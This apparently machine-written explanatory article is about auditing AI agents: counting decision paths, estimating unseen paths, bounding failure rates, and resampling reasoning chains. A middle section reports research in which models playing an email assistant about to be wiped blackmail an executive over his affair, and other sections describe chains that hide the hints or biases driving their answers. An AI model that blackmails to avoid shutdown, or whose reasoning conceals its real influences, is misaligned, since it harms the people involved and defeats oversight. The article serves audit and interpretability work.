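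When an agent's reasoning chain is empty, its tool calls and their results are still on record. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. A destructive command is easy to recognise without an explanation, but poor work is harder to judge because the actions alone may not show whether the model made a mistake or did badly on purpose.

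## Counting the decision paths of an AI agent

An agent's tool calls show what it did on one run, but even fairly short tasks allow far more possible runs than anyone could read. Testers of ordinary software have the same problem, so they cover units smaller than whole paths or estimate how much they have missed. Researchers have begun to apply both methods to agents.

### How fast the paths multiply

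Suppose an agent makes 20 choices in a task, with three options each time. That gives 3²⁰ decision paths, or about 3.5 billion. At one minute per path, one person would need more than 6,000 years to read them all without a break. A million people could finish in two and a half days, but each added choice triples the number of paths, so with 13 more choices they would need over 10,000 years.

Twenty choice points is not many. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note that coding agents often take more than 40 steps to fix a problem in a software project, and an agent processing a loan application with many documents might make hundreds of calls to other software.

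Most of these paths would almost never occur, so an auditor could try to read only the likely ones. Suppose the agent picks its usual option 90% of the time at each of the 20 points, and each of the other two 5% of the time. The most likely path then accounts for only 12% of runs, and the 801 paths with at most two unusual choices account for 68%. To cover 96% of runs, the auditor has to read all 87,441 paths with at most four unusual choices. That would take two months of reading, day and night, for one loan application.

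Real agents vary even on simple tasks. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models answer 200 questions ten times each, using only three tools to search for documents, retrieve them and give the answer. Runs averaged four to five steps, but ten runs on the same question still produced an average of 2.3 different action sequences for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Questions that took more steps also tended to produce more sequences. On coding tasks, where the agents could run any command, average length ranged from 10.5 steps for GPT-5 to 81.8 for Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models may be more consistent, but people also give them much longer tasks.

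### Branches, conditions and paths

Branch coverage requires far fewer tests than path coverage. Suppose a loan program makes 20 independent yes/no decisions. Two tests, one in which every answer is yes and one in which every answer is no, give full branch coverage because they exercise both sides of every decision. But there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations of answers, and these tests cover only two of them. If the program fails only when an applicant's overtime is irregular (a no) and the applicant already has a loan with the bank (a yes), both tests will pass.

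Standards for the most safety-critical flight software use a compromise called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). It requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For example, a program might approve a loan only if the debt ratio is at most 40%, the income is verified and the applicant has no recent default. Four tests are enough, one in which all three conditions hold and three in which a different single condition fails. With 20 such conditions, 21 tests would be enough, instead of the 1,048,576 needed to cover every combination.

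Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) detects when a program ignores a condition altogether. It can miss a fault that appears only when two conditions fail together, and it does not cover the different orders in which a program can make decisions.

Both criteria assume that a tester can list the decisions and choose inputs that force each one. An agent's model makes many of its decisions as it writes, so there is no complete list, and the same input can lead to different decisions. According to Huo and colleagues, there is no widely accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs. Developers read samples of trajectories, try edge cases and decide for themselves what failure rate is acceptable.

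### What counts as one path

To measure path coverage, a tester first has to define when two runs took the same path. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, March 2026), a report on testing agents after a change to their model, prompt or tools, defines a decision path as the sequence of actions in a run, each paired with the tool it used, if any. The actions are reasoning, calling a tool and responding. A loan agent might reason, call a credit check, call a calculator and respond.

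Under this definition, two runs can follow the same decision path and still differ in important ways. In the earlier loan example, a run that counts the overtime and a run that leaves it out may call the same tools in the same order, but the calculator receives $4,000 in the first and $3,000 in the second, and the decisions differ.

When agents repeat a task, they often call the same tools in the same order but give them different inputs. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between tool sequences averaged 0.87, while agreement between the tools' inputs averaged 0.69. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which also gave inputs a zero at any step where runs called different tools.

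Most differences in inputs, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another, seem to have been harmless. Agreement on tools predicted whether a task succeeded, but agreement on inputs did not. However, these were simulated tasks, and a weak correlation across 19 of them is little evidence about rare, serious errors such as paying the wrong account.

Exact matching can also separate runs that an auditor would treat as the same. If an agent repeats one search and then continues as before, the extra action makes a new path. *GraphACM* (2026) describes a method that merges equivalent states from different runs and compares what the agent does next. An auditor could use a similar approach to group runs that differ only by harmless extra steps, while adding the final decision and a few important inputs to the definition of a path. The count will depend heavily on these choices, so a path coverage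 figure is hard to interpret without knowing how a path was defined.

### Estimating how many paths remain unseen

To calculate path coverage, an auditor also needs the total number of possible paths, which nobody knows. Bhardwaj estimates it with a formula that ecologists developed to estimate how many species live in an area when they have seen only some of them. If an auditor runs an agent 100 times and finds 40 different paths, the formula gives an estimate of how many paths there are in total, including those the auditor hasn't seen.

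| Times a path appeared | Number of paths | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 24 | 24 |
| Twice | 8 | 16 |
| Three times or more | 8 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 100 |

The formula, called Chao1, uses the number of distinct paths (d), the number seen exactly once (f₁) and the number seen exactly twice (f₂):

estimated total ≈ d + f₁² / (2f₂) = 40 + 24² / (2 × 8) = 76

Estimated path coverage is therefore 40/76, or 53%. The estimate is based on the idea that if many paths have appeared only once and few have appeared twice, many more have probably not appeared at all.

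Chao1 tends to give a lower bound. It is about right when the rare paths, seen and unseen, are all equally likely. If some are much rarer than others, they almost never appear in the sample, so they don't affect f₁ or f₂. For example, this agent might have another million paths that together account for 0.1% of runs. A sample of 100 runs would miss all of them about nine times out of ten, and the estimate would still be 76. So the true coverage is probably below 53%.

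The estimate is also noisy. If the 101st run takes a new path, the estimated total rises to 80 and coverage falls to 51%. If that run instead repeats a path seen only once before, coverage rises to 58%. Bhardwaj notes that coverage can fall while testers are still finding new paths.

It is still unclear how well this works on real agents. Bhardwaj's experiments included 7,605 runs by five models and measured testing costs and changes in behaviour, but the results include no path coverage figures. The experiments also left out agents that take hundreds of steps, where most runs might well follow a unique path. If all 100 runs take different paths, f₂ is zero and the formula gives no answer.

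### How likely an unseen path is

For an auditor, the probability that the next run takes an unseen path is usually more useful than the number of unseen paths. This probability is called the missing mass, and the Good-Turing estimator estimates it as the share of runs whose path appeared only once, here 24/100 or 24%. The reason is that if each run in turn is held out and treated as the next run, 24 of the 100 take a path that does not appear among the other 99.

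The auditor has seen about half of the estimated paths, but these account for about 76% of the probability. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies the same estimator to the different meanings of a language model's answers. In software testing, Böhme's *STADS* (2018) introduced the comparison with species discovery. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), the chance that the next test reveals something new can measure the risk that remains when testing stops.

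An unseen path may be harmless, and the agent may fail on paths the auditor has already seen, so a 24% chance of an unseen path is not a 24% chance of failure. The estimate also assumes that each run is an independent draw from the same source. If a tester picks new inputs because earlier ones produced something interesting, the share of paths seen once no longer indicates what ordinary users will encounter.

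No estimator of the missing mass works for every distribution. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves this by constructing pairs of distributions that can produce the same sample, even though one has 40% more missing mass than the other. An estimator uses only the sample, so it gives the same answer for both and must be substantially wrong for at least one. However large the sample, every estimator fails for some distribution of this kind.

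The theorem is about relative error, so it matters little for an estimate of 24%. With 100 independent runs, the Good-Turing estimate typically falls within about ten percentage points of the truth, whatever the distribution. Relative error matters when the missing mass is tiny. An auditor cannot tell 0.01% from 0.1% with 100 runs, but over a million loan decisions that is the difference between about 100 and about 1,000 decisions on unseen paths. Good-Turing can achieve a small relative error on some distributions, including those in which many rare outcomes together remain fairly common. An auditor who relies on this needs evidence that the agent's paths follow such a distribution.

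### Counting parts that testers can list

Another approach is to count something finite instead of the unknown total of decision paths. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, May 2026) examined ten multi-agent systems with a total of 49 agents and 47 tools. The researchers used each system's code to list which agents could use which tools and which agents could hand work to one another. This gave 403 obligations, each of which at least one test should exercise.

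| What a test should do | Obligations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reach an agent | 49 | Not reported separately |
| Get an agent to use a tool it may use | 65 | 45 succeeded |
| Tempt an agent to use a tool it may not use | 248 | 23 led to a forbidden attempt |
| Get one agent to hand work to another | 41 | 31 succeeded |

A language model wrote a user's message for each obligation, and software checked whether the expected event occurred. If it did not, the model could revise the message, with up to five attempts allowed. One test required a general assistant to transfer a user to a Spanish-speaking assistant. The general assistant answered the first three messages itself, in Spanish or English, and transferred the user only after the fourth, which included a request to be connected to someone who could help in Spanish. In ordinary software, a tester could usually have forced that branch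 directly.

The 403 obligations are manageable because each concerns only one agent or one link, but tests that cover all of them can still miss a fault that needs three particular handovers in a row. Passing the tests is also weak evidence that the work is good. When the researchers had a tool return garbled data, the agent sometimes made up a plausible reply, and the test still passed because the agent had called the right tool without crashing.

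The 225 forbidden calls that never occurred don't prove safety either. If each attempt had a 10% chance of triggering a forbidden call, five independent attempts would all fail to trigger one 59% of the time. The researchers ran each evaluation only once, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small, older model, both to write the messages and to act as the agents.

Developers often leave even the countable parts untested. An agent consists of a model and the ordinary code around it, which reads the model's output, runs the tools and applies any restrictions. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, measured how thoroughly the existing tests for ten widely used open-source agents cover this code. In their October 2026 results, the tests exercised an average of 41.18% of the branches that depend on the model's output and 44.27% of the lines. Branch coverage ranged from 6.73% for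 RD-Agent to 83.09% for Kimi Code. The tests caught an average of 33.60% of the small bugs that the researchers planted in this code.

The researchers built a tool that writes tests for this kind of code, and it found 122 bugs in the agents' latest versions, 88 of them previously unknown. But it caught only 43 of 250 bugs that developers had already found. These figures concern only the code that handles the model's choices, so developers could test every branch that reads a loan decision and still not know how often the model makes the wrong one.

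Written instructions also provide a finite list of requirements. In *Skill Coverage*, Tan, Huang and Sun (2026) broke down "skills", reusable documents that tell an agent how to do a type of task, into separate requirements, such as using formulas for calculated values in a spreadsheet. On average, runs on a standard benchmark exercised 38.66% to 45.51% of these requirements, depending on the agent and model. An agent could therefore score well on the benchmark without encountering the situations that more than half of the requirements were written for.

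### What a clean sample proves

An auditor can learn something about the overall failure rate without knowing the number of paths. Suppose the auditor reads 300 independent runs and finds no failures. If the agent fails with probability *p*, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

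When a sample of *n* runs contains no failures, the bound is close to 3/*n*. A single failure among the 300 runs would raise it to about 1.6%.

This bound assumes that readers notice every failure. If they catch only half, the chance that a run fails and draws an objection is *p*/2, so the bound doubles to 2%. In Park and colleagues' experiment, readers caught only 31% of missing steps when the verdict was the expected one. At that rate, the bound after 300 runs without an objection would be 3.2%.

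A bound of 1% may still be too high. A bank that decides 10,000 applications a month could get 100 of them wrong. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs, and 0.01% takes about 30,000. Bhardwaj puts the cost of a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so the 300 runs for a 1% bound would cost $1,500 to $4,500, and 30,000 runs would cost $150,000 to $450,000, not including the cost of human review.

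The runs also have to be independent. Mehta points out that this fails if earlier runs change a database that later ones use. Bhardwaj warns that a provider may return stored responses or update the model during the test. Repeating the same cases causes a similar problem. If the auditor runs each of 30 applications ten times and the agent always makes the same decision on a given application, the 300 runs contain only 30 independent results, so the upper bound across applications is almost 10%.

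### When the inputs change

The bound applies only while the mix of inputs stays the same as when the sample was taken. Suppose 1% of a bank's applicants are self-employed, and the agent mishandles half of their applications but no others. Its overall failure rate is 0.5%, and 300 runs will show no failures 22% of the time. If the bank then advertises to self-employed people and they come to make up 20% of applicants, the same agent's failure rate rises to 10%.

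An agent can also change without an update. Richard, Frase and colleagues note in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (August 2026) that an agent with memory that persists between runs may not be the same system from one week to the next. An agent also chooses its own sources of information, so testers cannot specify every input in advance. After reviewing 240 documented testing practices, Richard, Frase and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support broad claims about how such a system will behave.

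They do think testers can support narrower claims, such as those about a limited set of tasks and conditions, and they recommend stating when a test result expires. The bank could discard its 300-run result whenever it changes the model or the tools, or when the mix of applicants moves outside a set range. It would also have to monitor that mix, and could still miss a change it had not thought to measure.

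### Whether full coverage is necessary

Full path coverage may be unnecessary because many paths lead to the same result and an auditor cares about only a few kinds of failure. A bank might not mind how an agent searches a file as long as the agent never approves a loan above the 40% limit. The bank can enforce this with ordinary code that recalculates the ratio and blocks the approval if the ratio is too high. The check applies to every path, including ones nobody has seen.

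Such a restriction does not prevent harm from permitted actions. The agent could still refuse qualified applicants, or calculate a ratio below 40% by counting overtime that will soon end. The restriction also has to be in the code, not only in the agent's instructions. In Kahani and Bagherzadeh's tests, messages that never named a forbidden tool still led agents to try to use one. The code needs testing too, although Xiong and colleagues found that developers generally test such guards better than other code that depends on the model.

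A formal proof could show that the guard works for every possible input, but not that the income figure it receives is right.

The bank can also spend more of its reading time on decisions where a mistake would be costly. Suppose it handles 500 large loans and 9,500 small ones a month and can review 300 decisions. The table shows the 95% upper bound on the failure rate in each group if every reviewed decision is correct.

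| Loans | Even sampling | Bound | Sampling weighted by risk | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 large | 15 read | 18% | 200 read | 1.5% |
| 9,500 small | 285 read | 1.0% | 100 read | 3.0% |

If a mistake costs $10,000 on a large loan and $100 on a small one, losses at these bounds would be about $915,000 a month with even sampling and about $102,000 with weighted sampling. The review cannot rule out losses this large, but actual losses could be far smaller. Weighted sampling gives a looser bound on small loans, which matters if mistakes there cost more than the bank assumed.

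Some risks are harder to see than the size of a loan. Disagreement between repeated runs of the same case may signal them. With three of Mehta's four models, single runs were right 74% to 82% of the time, but when three runs agreed, the answer was right 87% to 88% of the time. The bank could run each application three times and send those with conflicting answers to a person, though this would take three times as much computing.

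About one in eight of the unanimous answers was still wrong. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the agent followed only one or two action sequences in ten runs and its majority answer was marked wrong, though some of these answers were correct but worded differently. A review triggered by disagreement will never catch an agent that makes the same mistake every time, so the bank should also read a random sample of the decisions on which all three runs agreed.

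## Resampling the alternatives to a single reasoning chain

Repeated runs of a whole case show how often a model's answers differ, but not where in the chain the runs diverge. Resampling from different points within the chain can show this. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that one chain is too little evidence about a model that could have written many others. They resampled chains to test whether the reasons models wrote down for blackmailing someone had any effect, and to trace hints and biases that the chains never mentioned.

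### Runs with and without a sentence

The basic method comes from Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*. To measure how much one sentence matters, the researchers do the following:

1. Cut the chain just before the sentence and have the model continue to a final answer 100 times.
2. Cut the chain just after the sentence and have the model continue another 100 times.
3. Set aside the runs from the earlier cut in which the model replaced the sentence with one that means much the same.
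4. Compare the outcomes of the remaining runs with those from the later cut.

In the loan example, the model approves in all 100 runs when the sentence "The overtime is regular" is kept, and in 90 of 100 when the chain is cut just before it and resampled. This difference of ten percentage points understates the sentence's effect, because 90 of the resampled runs say again that the overtime is regular. The other ten call it uncertain and all end in refusal, so the sentence decided the outcome.

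Software judges whether two sentences mean the same by turning each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculating how similar the lists are. Pairs below the median similarity in the dataset count as different. The importance of a sentence is then the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

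Sᵢ is the sentence, Tᵢ is the one the model writes in its place, and ≉ means that the two differ in meaning. A′ is the outcome without the sentence and A the outcome with it. For each possible outcome, one divides its probability without the sentence by its probability with it, takes the logarithm and multiplies by the probability without the sentence. The importance is the sum of these terms. Suppose 90% of runs end in approval with some sentence and 50% without it:

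0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ 0.51

If 88% ended in approval without the sentence, the importance would be about 0.002. Two samples of 100 runs from the same distribution differ by about 0.01 on average by chance, so a single result of 0.002 is not evidence of an effect. The measure also doesn't show whether the sentence made a given answer more or less likely. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, point out that it can rise just because probability moved between two irrelevant answers.

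The older truncation test interrupts the model's reasoning and makes it answer immediately, so the test can miss the sentence that changed the course of the reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues asked a model how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was initially heading towards 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, but the right answer is 19 because the leading zero does not count. In sentence 13, it decided to convert the number to decimal first. Resampling showed that the chance of a correct answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and then jumped at sentence 13. When forced to answer right after sentence 13, the model still got it wrong because it had not yet done the conversion.

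### Ideas that come back

A model often restates a deleted idea a few sentences later. If someone deletes "The bank's limit is 40%" from the loan chain, the model will probably restate the limit when comparing the ratio with it. Almost every run then contains the limit, so the two groups have similar outcomes and the sentence looks unimportant.

Macar and colleagues repeatedly remove an idea from a reasoning chain until it stops coming back. They delete the sentence that expresses it, let the model continue, and look in the new text for the sentence closest in meaning. If that sentence is close enough, they cut the chain there and let the model continue again. The idea's resilience is the number of rounds it survives. A stricter version of the importance measure uses only runs in which nothing like the deleted sentence appears anywhere in the rest of the chain.

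Keeping only the runs in which an idea never returns solves one problem but makes the sample non-random. If a chain never again mentions a plan to threaten someone, it will rarely end in a threat. A planning sentence can therefore score highly partly because of how the researchers select the runs. A low score is harder to explain by this selection.

### Survival and blackmail

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a scenario adapted from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a fictional consulting firm. It is 4:53 p.m., and the emails reveal that the company will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. For each of four open models (a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, Llama Nemotron Ultra and DeepSeek-R1), Macar and colleagues collected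 20 chains that led to blackmail and resampled every sentence 100 times.

The chains contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", followed by remarks on Kyle's affair and a plan to threaten him with exposure. The resampling results do not support the conclusion that the model blackmailed Kyle in order to survive, though someone who read one of the chains would probably draw it. Statements about survival disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, fewer than any other type of sentence, and their importance on the stricter measure was about 0.001 to 0.003. Planning sentences mattered more. On the simpler measure, which does not account for ideas that come back, all types of sentence seemed about equally important.

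Adding statements about survival to the chains made almost no difference either. Macar and colleagues suspect that the models wrote these statements to justify a decision that came from spotting leverage over Kyle and making a plan. They do not claim that the models had no drive to survive, since the emails about the wipe stay in the prompt when a sentence is deleted, and a model could act on them without mentioning survival.

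Sentences about survival could still be a useful warning sign if they often accompany blackmail. But a developer who trained a model to stop writing them should not expect the blackmail to stop.

### Sentences the model would have written itself

Many tests of reasoning chains use handwritten edits, such as changing "35%" to "55%" in the loan example. Macar and colleagues call an edit off-policy if the model would be unlikely to write the new text at that point. They make an on-policy edit by sampling many possible next sentences from the model and choosing one with the meaning they want.

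They compared the two by adding doubts, ethical concerns and similar thoughts to chains in the blackmail scenario and in a related one about whistleblowing. Most off-policy sentences, whether handwritten or copied from other chains, had almost no effect on the final decision. On-policy sentences had larger effects and, for some kinds of thought, eliminated the blackmail or whistleblowing. The table shows what happened in the text immediately after an insertion, including in a separate test on mathematics problems.

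| Task | Inserted sentence | Ignored | Acknowledged, but same plan | Plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Blackmail | On-policy | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | Handwritten | 14.0% | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Whistleblowing | On-policy | 7.1% | 5.5% | 87.4% |
| Mathematics | Handwritten | 9.2% | 26.2% | 64.7% |
| Mathematics | On-policy | 32.3% | 12.6% | 55.1% |

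In one blackmail chain, the researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this" after a remark about Kyle's passcode, and the model went on to discuss his keycard. In another, the model speculated that Kyle's girlfriend might have the passcode, then wrote "However, that's speculative" and turned to emailing the board instead. The on-policy sentence fits its context better, but it is also more specific, which may explain some of the difference.

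In mathematics, the model ignored on-policy sentences more often than handwritten ones, perhaps because a correction to a calculation depends less on context. If a handwritten change to a step has no effect, an auditor should be careful about concluding that the step itself has none. This applies to the wrong steps that Jia and Mu planted, although most were in mathematics and exam questions, where handwritten edits may work better. On-policy edits are limited to what the model would write. If it would never write "55%" at that point, only a handwritten edit can test how it handles the mistake.

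### A hint spread over the whole chain

Models can follow a hint without mentioning it. Macar and colleagues studied where in the reasoning chain such a hint takes effect. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions, with and without a note that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. On 40 questions, the note raised the share of runs giving that answer by at least ten percentage points. For each of these questions, the researchers picked a chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the note from the prompt, pasted in the first sentence of the chain and had the model continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on.

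The more of the chain Macar and colleagues pasted in, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The share usually rose gradually, and they write in their slides for a 2026 conference that there was "no single pivot point". The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to check something again. The word "Wait", which often begins a correction, appeared 30% less often in hinted chains.

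The blog post *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning* gives figures for 28 of these questions. The model chose the hinted answer 30% of the time with none of the chain and 99% with all of it. This increase is not surprising, because a chain has usually made its answer obvious by its last sentence. The post also reports that two smaller models mostly followed the chains when these were pasted in. But they followed chains that led to the right answer about as readily, so the experiment does not show that biased reasoning is especially persuasive. The published data also had only 38 different questions, some of them repeated.

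This is a problem for audits that look for one bad step. If the share rises from 30% to 99% over 30 sentences, each sentence adds 2.3 points on average. Du and colleagues calculate that detecting a change of 10 points between two cuts can take about 392 runs at each. By the same formula, detecting a change of 2.3 points would take about 7,400 runs at each. A reader might still find a mistake, since a chain that reaches a wrong answer must contain at least one false or unsupported step, but nobody asked people to check these chains, so this is untested. Even if a reader found the step, correcting it may change little if the other sentences favour the same answer. Running the question with and without the hint and comparing the answers would be an easier way to detect its influence.

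The results differ when the hint stays in the prompt. Du and colleagues asked a small Qwen model to judge 100 moral disputes, with and without a hint about who was in the right. They called a step consequential if it changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 points. Such a step appeared in 58% of chains without the hint and 15% with it. The hint often settled the answer before the reasoning began, so no later sentence could change it much. This is compatible with the findings of Macar and colleagues, because they removed the hint and then measured how much of its influence remained in the text.

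### Bias across thousands of job assessments

Hidden influences matter more when a model makes decisions about people. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview applicants for a mid-level IT job. They used eight résumés on which the model's answers varied. Each résumé appeared under four names, which suggested a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman and a White man. They generated 500 chains for each combination of résumé and name, or 16,000 in all.

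Resampling each sentence 100 times would have taken too much compute, so the researchers continued each chain only once from every sentence. They then sorted the sentences for each résumé into 32 groups by meaning and calculated the average change in interview rate after a sentence from each group. This method estimates the usual effect of a type of sentence, but it is less precise about any single chain.

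Some harmless remarks had surprisingly large effects. For one résumé, noting in the reasoning that the applicant was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points. The reminder that "the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised it by up to 7.5 points, perhaps because an interview is a lower bar than a job offer. By contrast, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" had almost no effect because the earlier text had already settled the decision, even though 99% of chains containing it ended in a refusal.

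Many of the effects were only a point or two and may be noise. With one continuation per cut, a group of 2,000 sentences would have a standard error of up to about 1.6 points. The researchers report that remarks about being overqualified tended to lead to refusals, yet "So maybe he's overqualified" is among the sentences that most favoured an interview on four of the eight résumés, possibly because the sentence before it had already made an interview less likely.

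The model wrote some types of sentence more often for applicants with names suggesting a Black woman and others more often for those with names suggesting a White man. These differences correlated with the sentences' effects on the decision (*r* = 0.25), consistent with the bias in the decisions. In a separate regression, the choice of sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect. That regression did not use resampling, and its result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. The percentage would also be too high if some of the sentence types included sentences that only announced the decision.

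A reviewer who reads only one chain would find nothing to object to, because the applicant is bilingual and the model may mention this for any applicant. The bias shows only in how often the model makes such remarks about different people, so an auditor has to compare many chains.

### Sudden and gradual changes of answer

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that in most of the chains tested, a single sentence took the model from having no clear answer to its final answer. Gemma models often reached that point after 13% to 23% of the chain, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The text after that sentence had little influence on the answer.

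Du and colleagues found both patterns. When a small Qwen model reasoned at length and got a problem wrong, the wrong answer gained support gradually in 59% of cases and suddenly in 24%. Without extended reasoning, sudden changes were slightly more common than gradual ones. Steps with a large effect were rare (about 2% of steps in the shorter chains) and can be hard to recognise. In one geometry problem, a step that flagged a possible error in the problem setup had no effect. A later step, in almost the same words, flagged a possible error in the coordinates of point A. That check uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability of the model's final answer from about 52% to 94%.

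Readers in a study by Levy and colleagues could not pick out influential sentences by reading, and AI judges struggle with this too. Du and colleagues trained models to find consequential steps. On familiar problem sets, 55% to 60% of the steps that the stronger of these models ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential in chains with wrong answers. In chains with right answers, only 8% to 16% were. A step with no measurable effect may still be logically necessary. For example, if a model is certain to work out a subtotal correctly, writing it down does not change the odds of a right answer.

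In September 2026, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, described a way to follow all the competing answers through a chain. They had the model continue 16 times from every sixteenth token and recorded how often each answer came up. In one chain, 12 was the most likely answer at first, but support then moved to 18. A measure of uncertainty alone can miss such a switch, because a model that is 90% sure of 12 is exactly as uncertain as one that is 90% sure of 18. The researchers sorted chains into eight types:

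| Type | Final answer | When the right answer was the most likely one |
|---|---|---|
| Stable success | Right | Throughout |
| Rescue | Right | At the end, but not at the start |
| Detour success | Right | At the start and end, but not throughout |
| Fragile success | Right | Not at the end |
| Never discovered | Wrong | Never |
| Escape | Wrong | At the start, but not at the end |
| Failed rescue | Wrong | Only for a time in between |
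| Stochastic miss | Wrong | At the end |

These distinctions could help an auditor decide what to do next. After an escape, the auditor could look for the point where the right answer stopped being the most likely. After a stochastic miss, rerunning the case may help more than rereading the chain. A fragile success would pass any check of the final answer, but another run would quite likely get it wrong.

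With only 16 continuations per point, some of the apparent switches are sampling noise. If one of two answers has a true probability of 60%, the other will still appear more often in 14% of such samples. The researchers tested sixteen open models of up to 34 billion parameters on short problems, and they leave open whether the method helps predict or prevent errors.

An agent can change its preferred action many times before it acts. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an average of 6.0 changes before the preference settled, typically around the middle of the chain. Agents usually state a decision in the text only after they have made it. In one count, they named a direction as their answer 29 times before the preference settled and 1,751 times afterward.

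### What resampling costs and misses

Suppose an auditor wants to resample 20 chains of 50 sentences each, with 100 continuations per sentence. This takes 20 × 50 × 100 = 100,000 continuations, because those that start after one sentence can be reused as those that start before the next. The chains in *Thought Anchors* averaged about 29 tokens per sentence, and a continuation covers about half a chain on average. The total is then about 75 million tokens, about 2,500 times as many as in the original chains, which would cost about $375 at a hypothetical $5 per million tokens.

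Measuring resilience takes further rounds of resampling, and the number of tokens needed grows with the square of a chain's length. Chains of 144 sentences, the average in *Thought Anchors*, would need about eight times as many tokens. Resampling agents is far more expensive. If a complete run costs $5 to $15, as Bhardwaj estimates, and a continuation costs half as much, 100,000 continuations would cost $250,000 to $750,000.

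An auditor can save money by resampling only a few points at first. If the answer changes suddenly at one sentence, the auditor can find that sentence by repeatedly halving the part of the chain that contains it, which takes about six cuts instead of 50. This does not work for gradual changes, and it can miss an answer that loses its lead and regains it between two cuts. Du and colleagues instead combine neighbouring points where the probability seems constant. With 50 runs at each of 25 points, they have 1,250 runs on one side of a possible jump.

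Nobody can read 100,000 continuations, so Macar and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini sort the blackmail outcomes into six categories, from acceptance to explicit threats. The results depend on its classifications and on how the software determines whether two sentences mean the same thing. "The overtime counts" and "The overtime does not count" share most of their words and may get a high similarity score, in which case the method would discard the runs that matter most. A median threshold also treats half of all pairs as different, regardless of content. When a model almost always writes the same thing, few replacements differ in meaning, and the whole estimate might depend on only three runs out of 100.

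Resampling can still miss rare branches, which are also a problem when auditors estimate unseen paths. An alternative that the model chooses 1% of the time has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 continuations.

Finally, the auditor needs the raw chain, which many providers withhold, and a way to restart the model partway through it. Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning to developers in encrypted blocks, and for some accounts its service rejects a request if anything before such a block has changed. When a provider restricts access like this, outside auditors can still rerun a case from the beginning as often as they can afford, but only the provider can resample from the middle of a chain.

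## Detecting wrong steps from the model's internal computation

Resampling shows how a step affects what follows, but not whether the step is correct. Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine the computation behind a step. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether that computation looks different when the step is wrong. Meta's researchers first released the method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), in October 2025. It beat every method they compared it with, but to catch nearly all errors in school word problems with CRV, an auditor would still have to read about four-fifths of the steps.

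### How the method judges a step

The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model with 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token separately. An MLP works with thousands of numbers at once, and a single number rarely corresponds to anything a person could name.

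CRV's first stage replaces each MLP with a transcoder, a network trained to produce the same output from the same input. Each transcoder has 131,072 features but uses only the 128 most active at each token. Because so few are active at once, a feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as multiplication.

In the second stage, software builds an attribution graph for the step. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the candidates for the next token. Each arrow shows how much one node contributed to a later one:

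contribution = activation of the source × strength of its connection to the target

Suppose a multiplication feature has an activation of 3 and a connection of strength 0.5 to the token "×", and an addition feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of strength 0.4 to "+". The first adds 1.5 to the score of "×" and the second adds 0.8 to the score of "+", so the model is more likely to multiply. Real graphs contain up to 4,096 features, and many affect the output only through other features.

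The third stage removes the least influential parts of the graph, keeping about 80% of the total influence on the output, and summarises what remains as a list of numbers. These include how many features remain, how active they are, which layers they are in, how densely they are connected and how long the path is from the question to the output.

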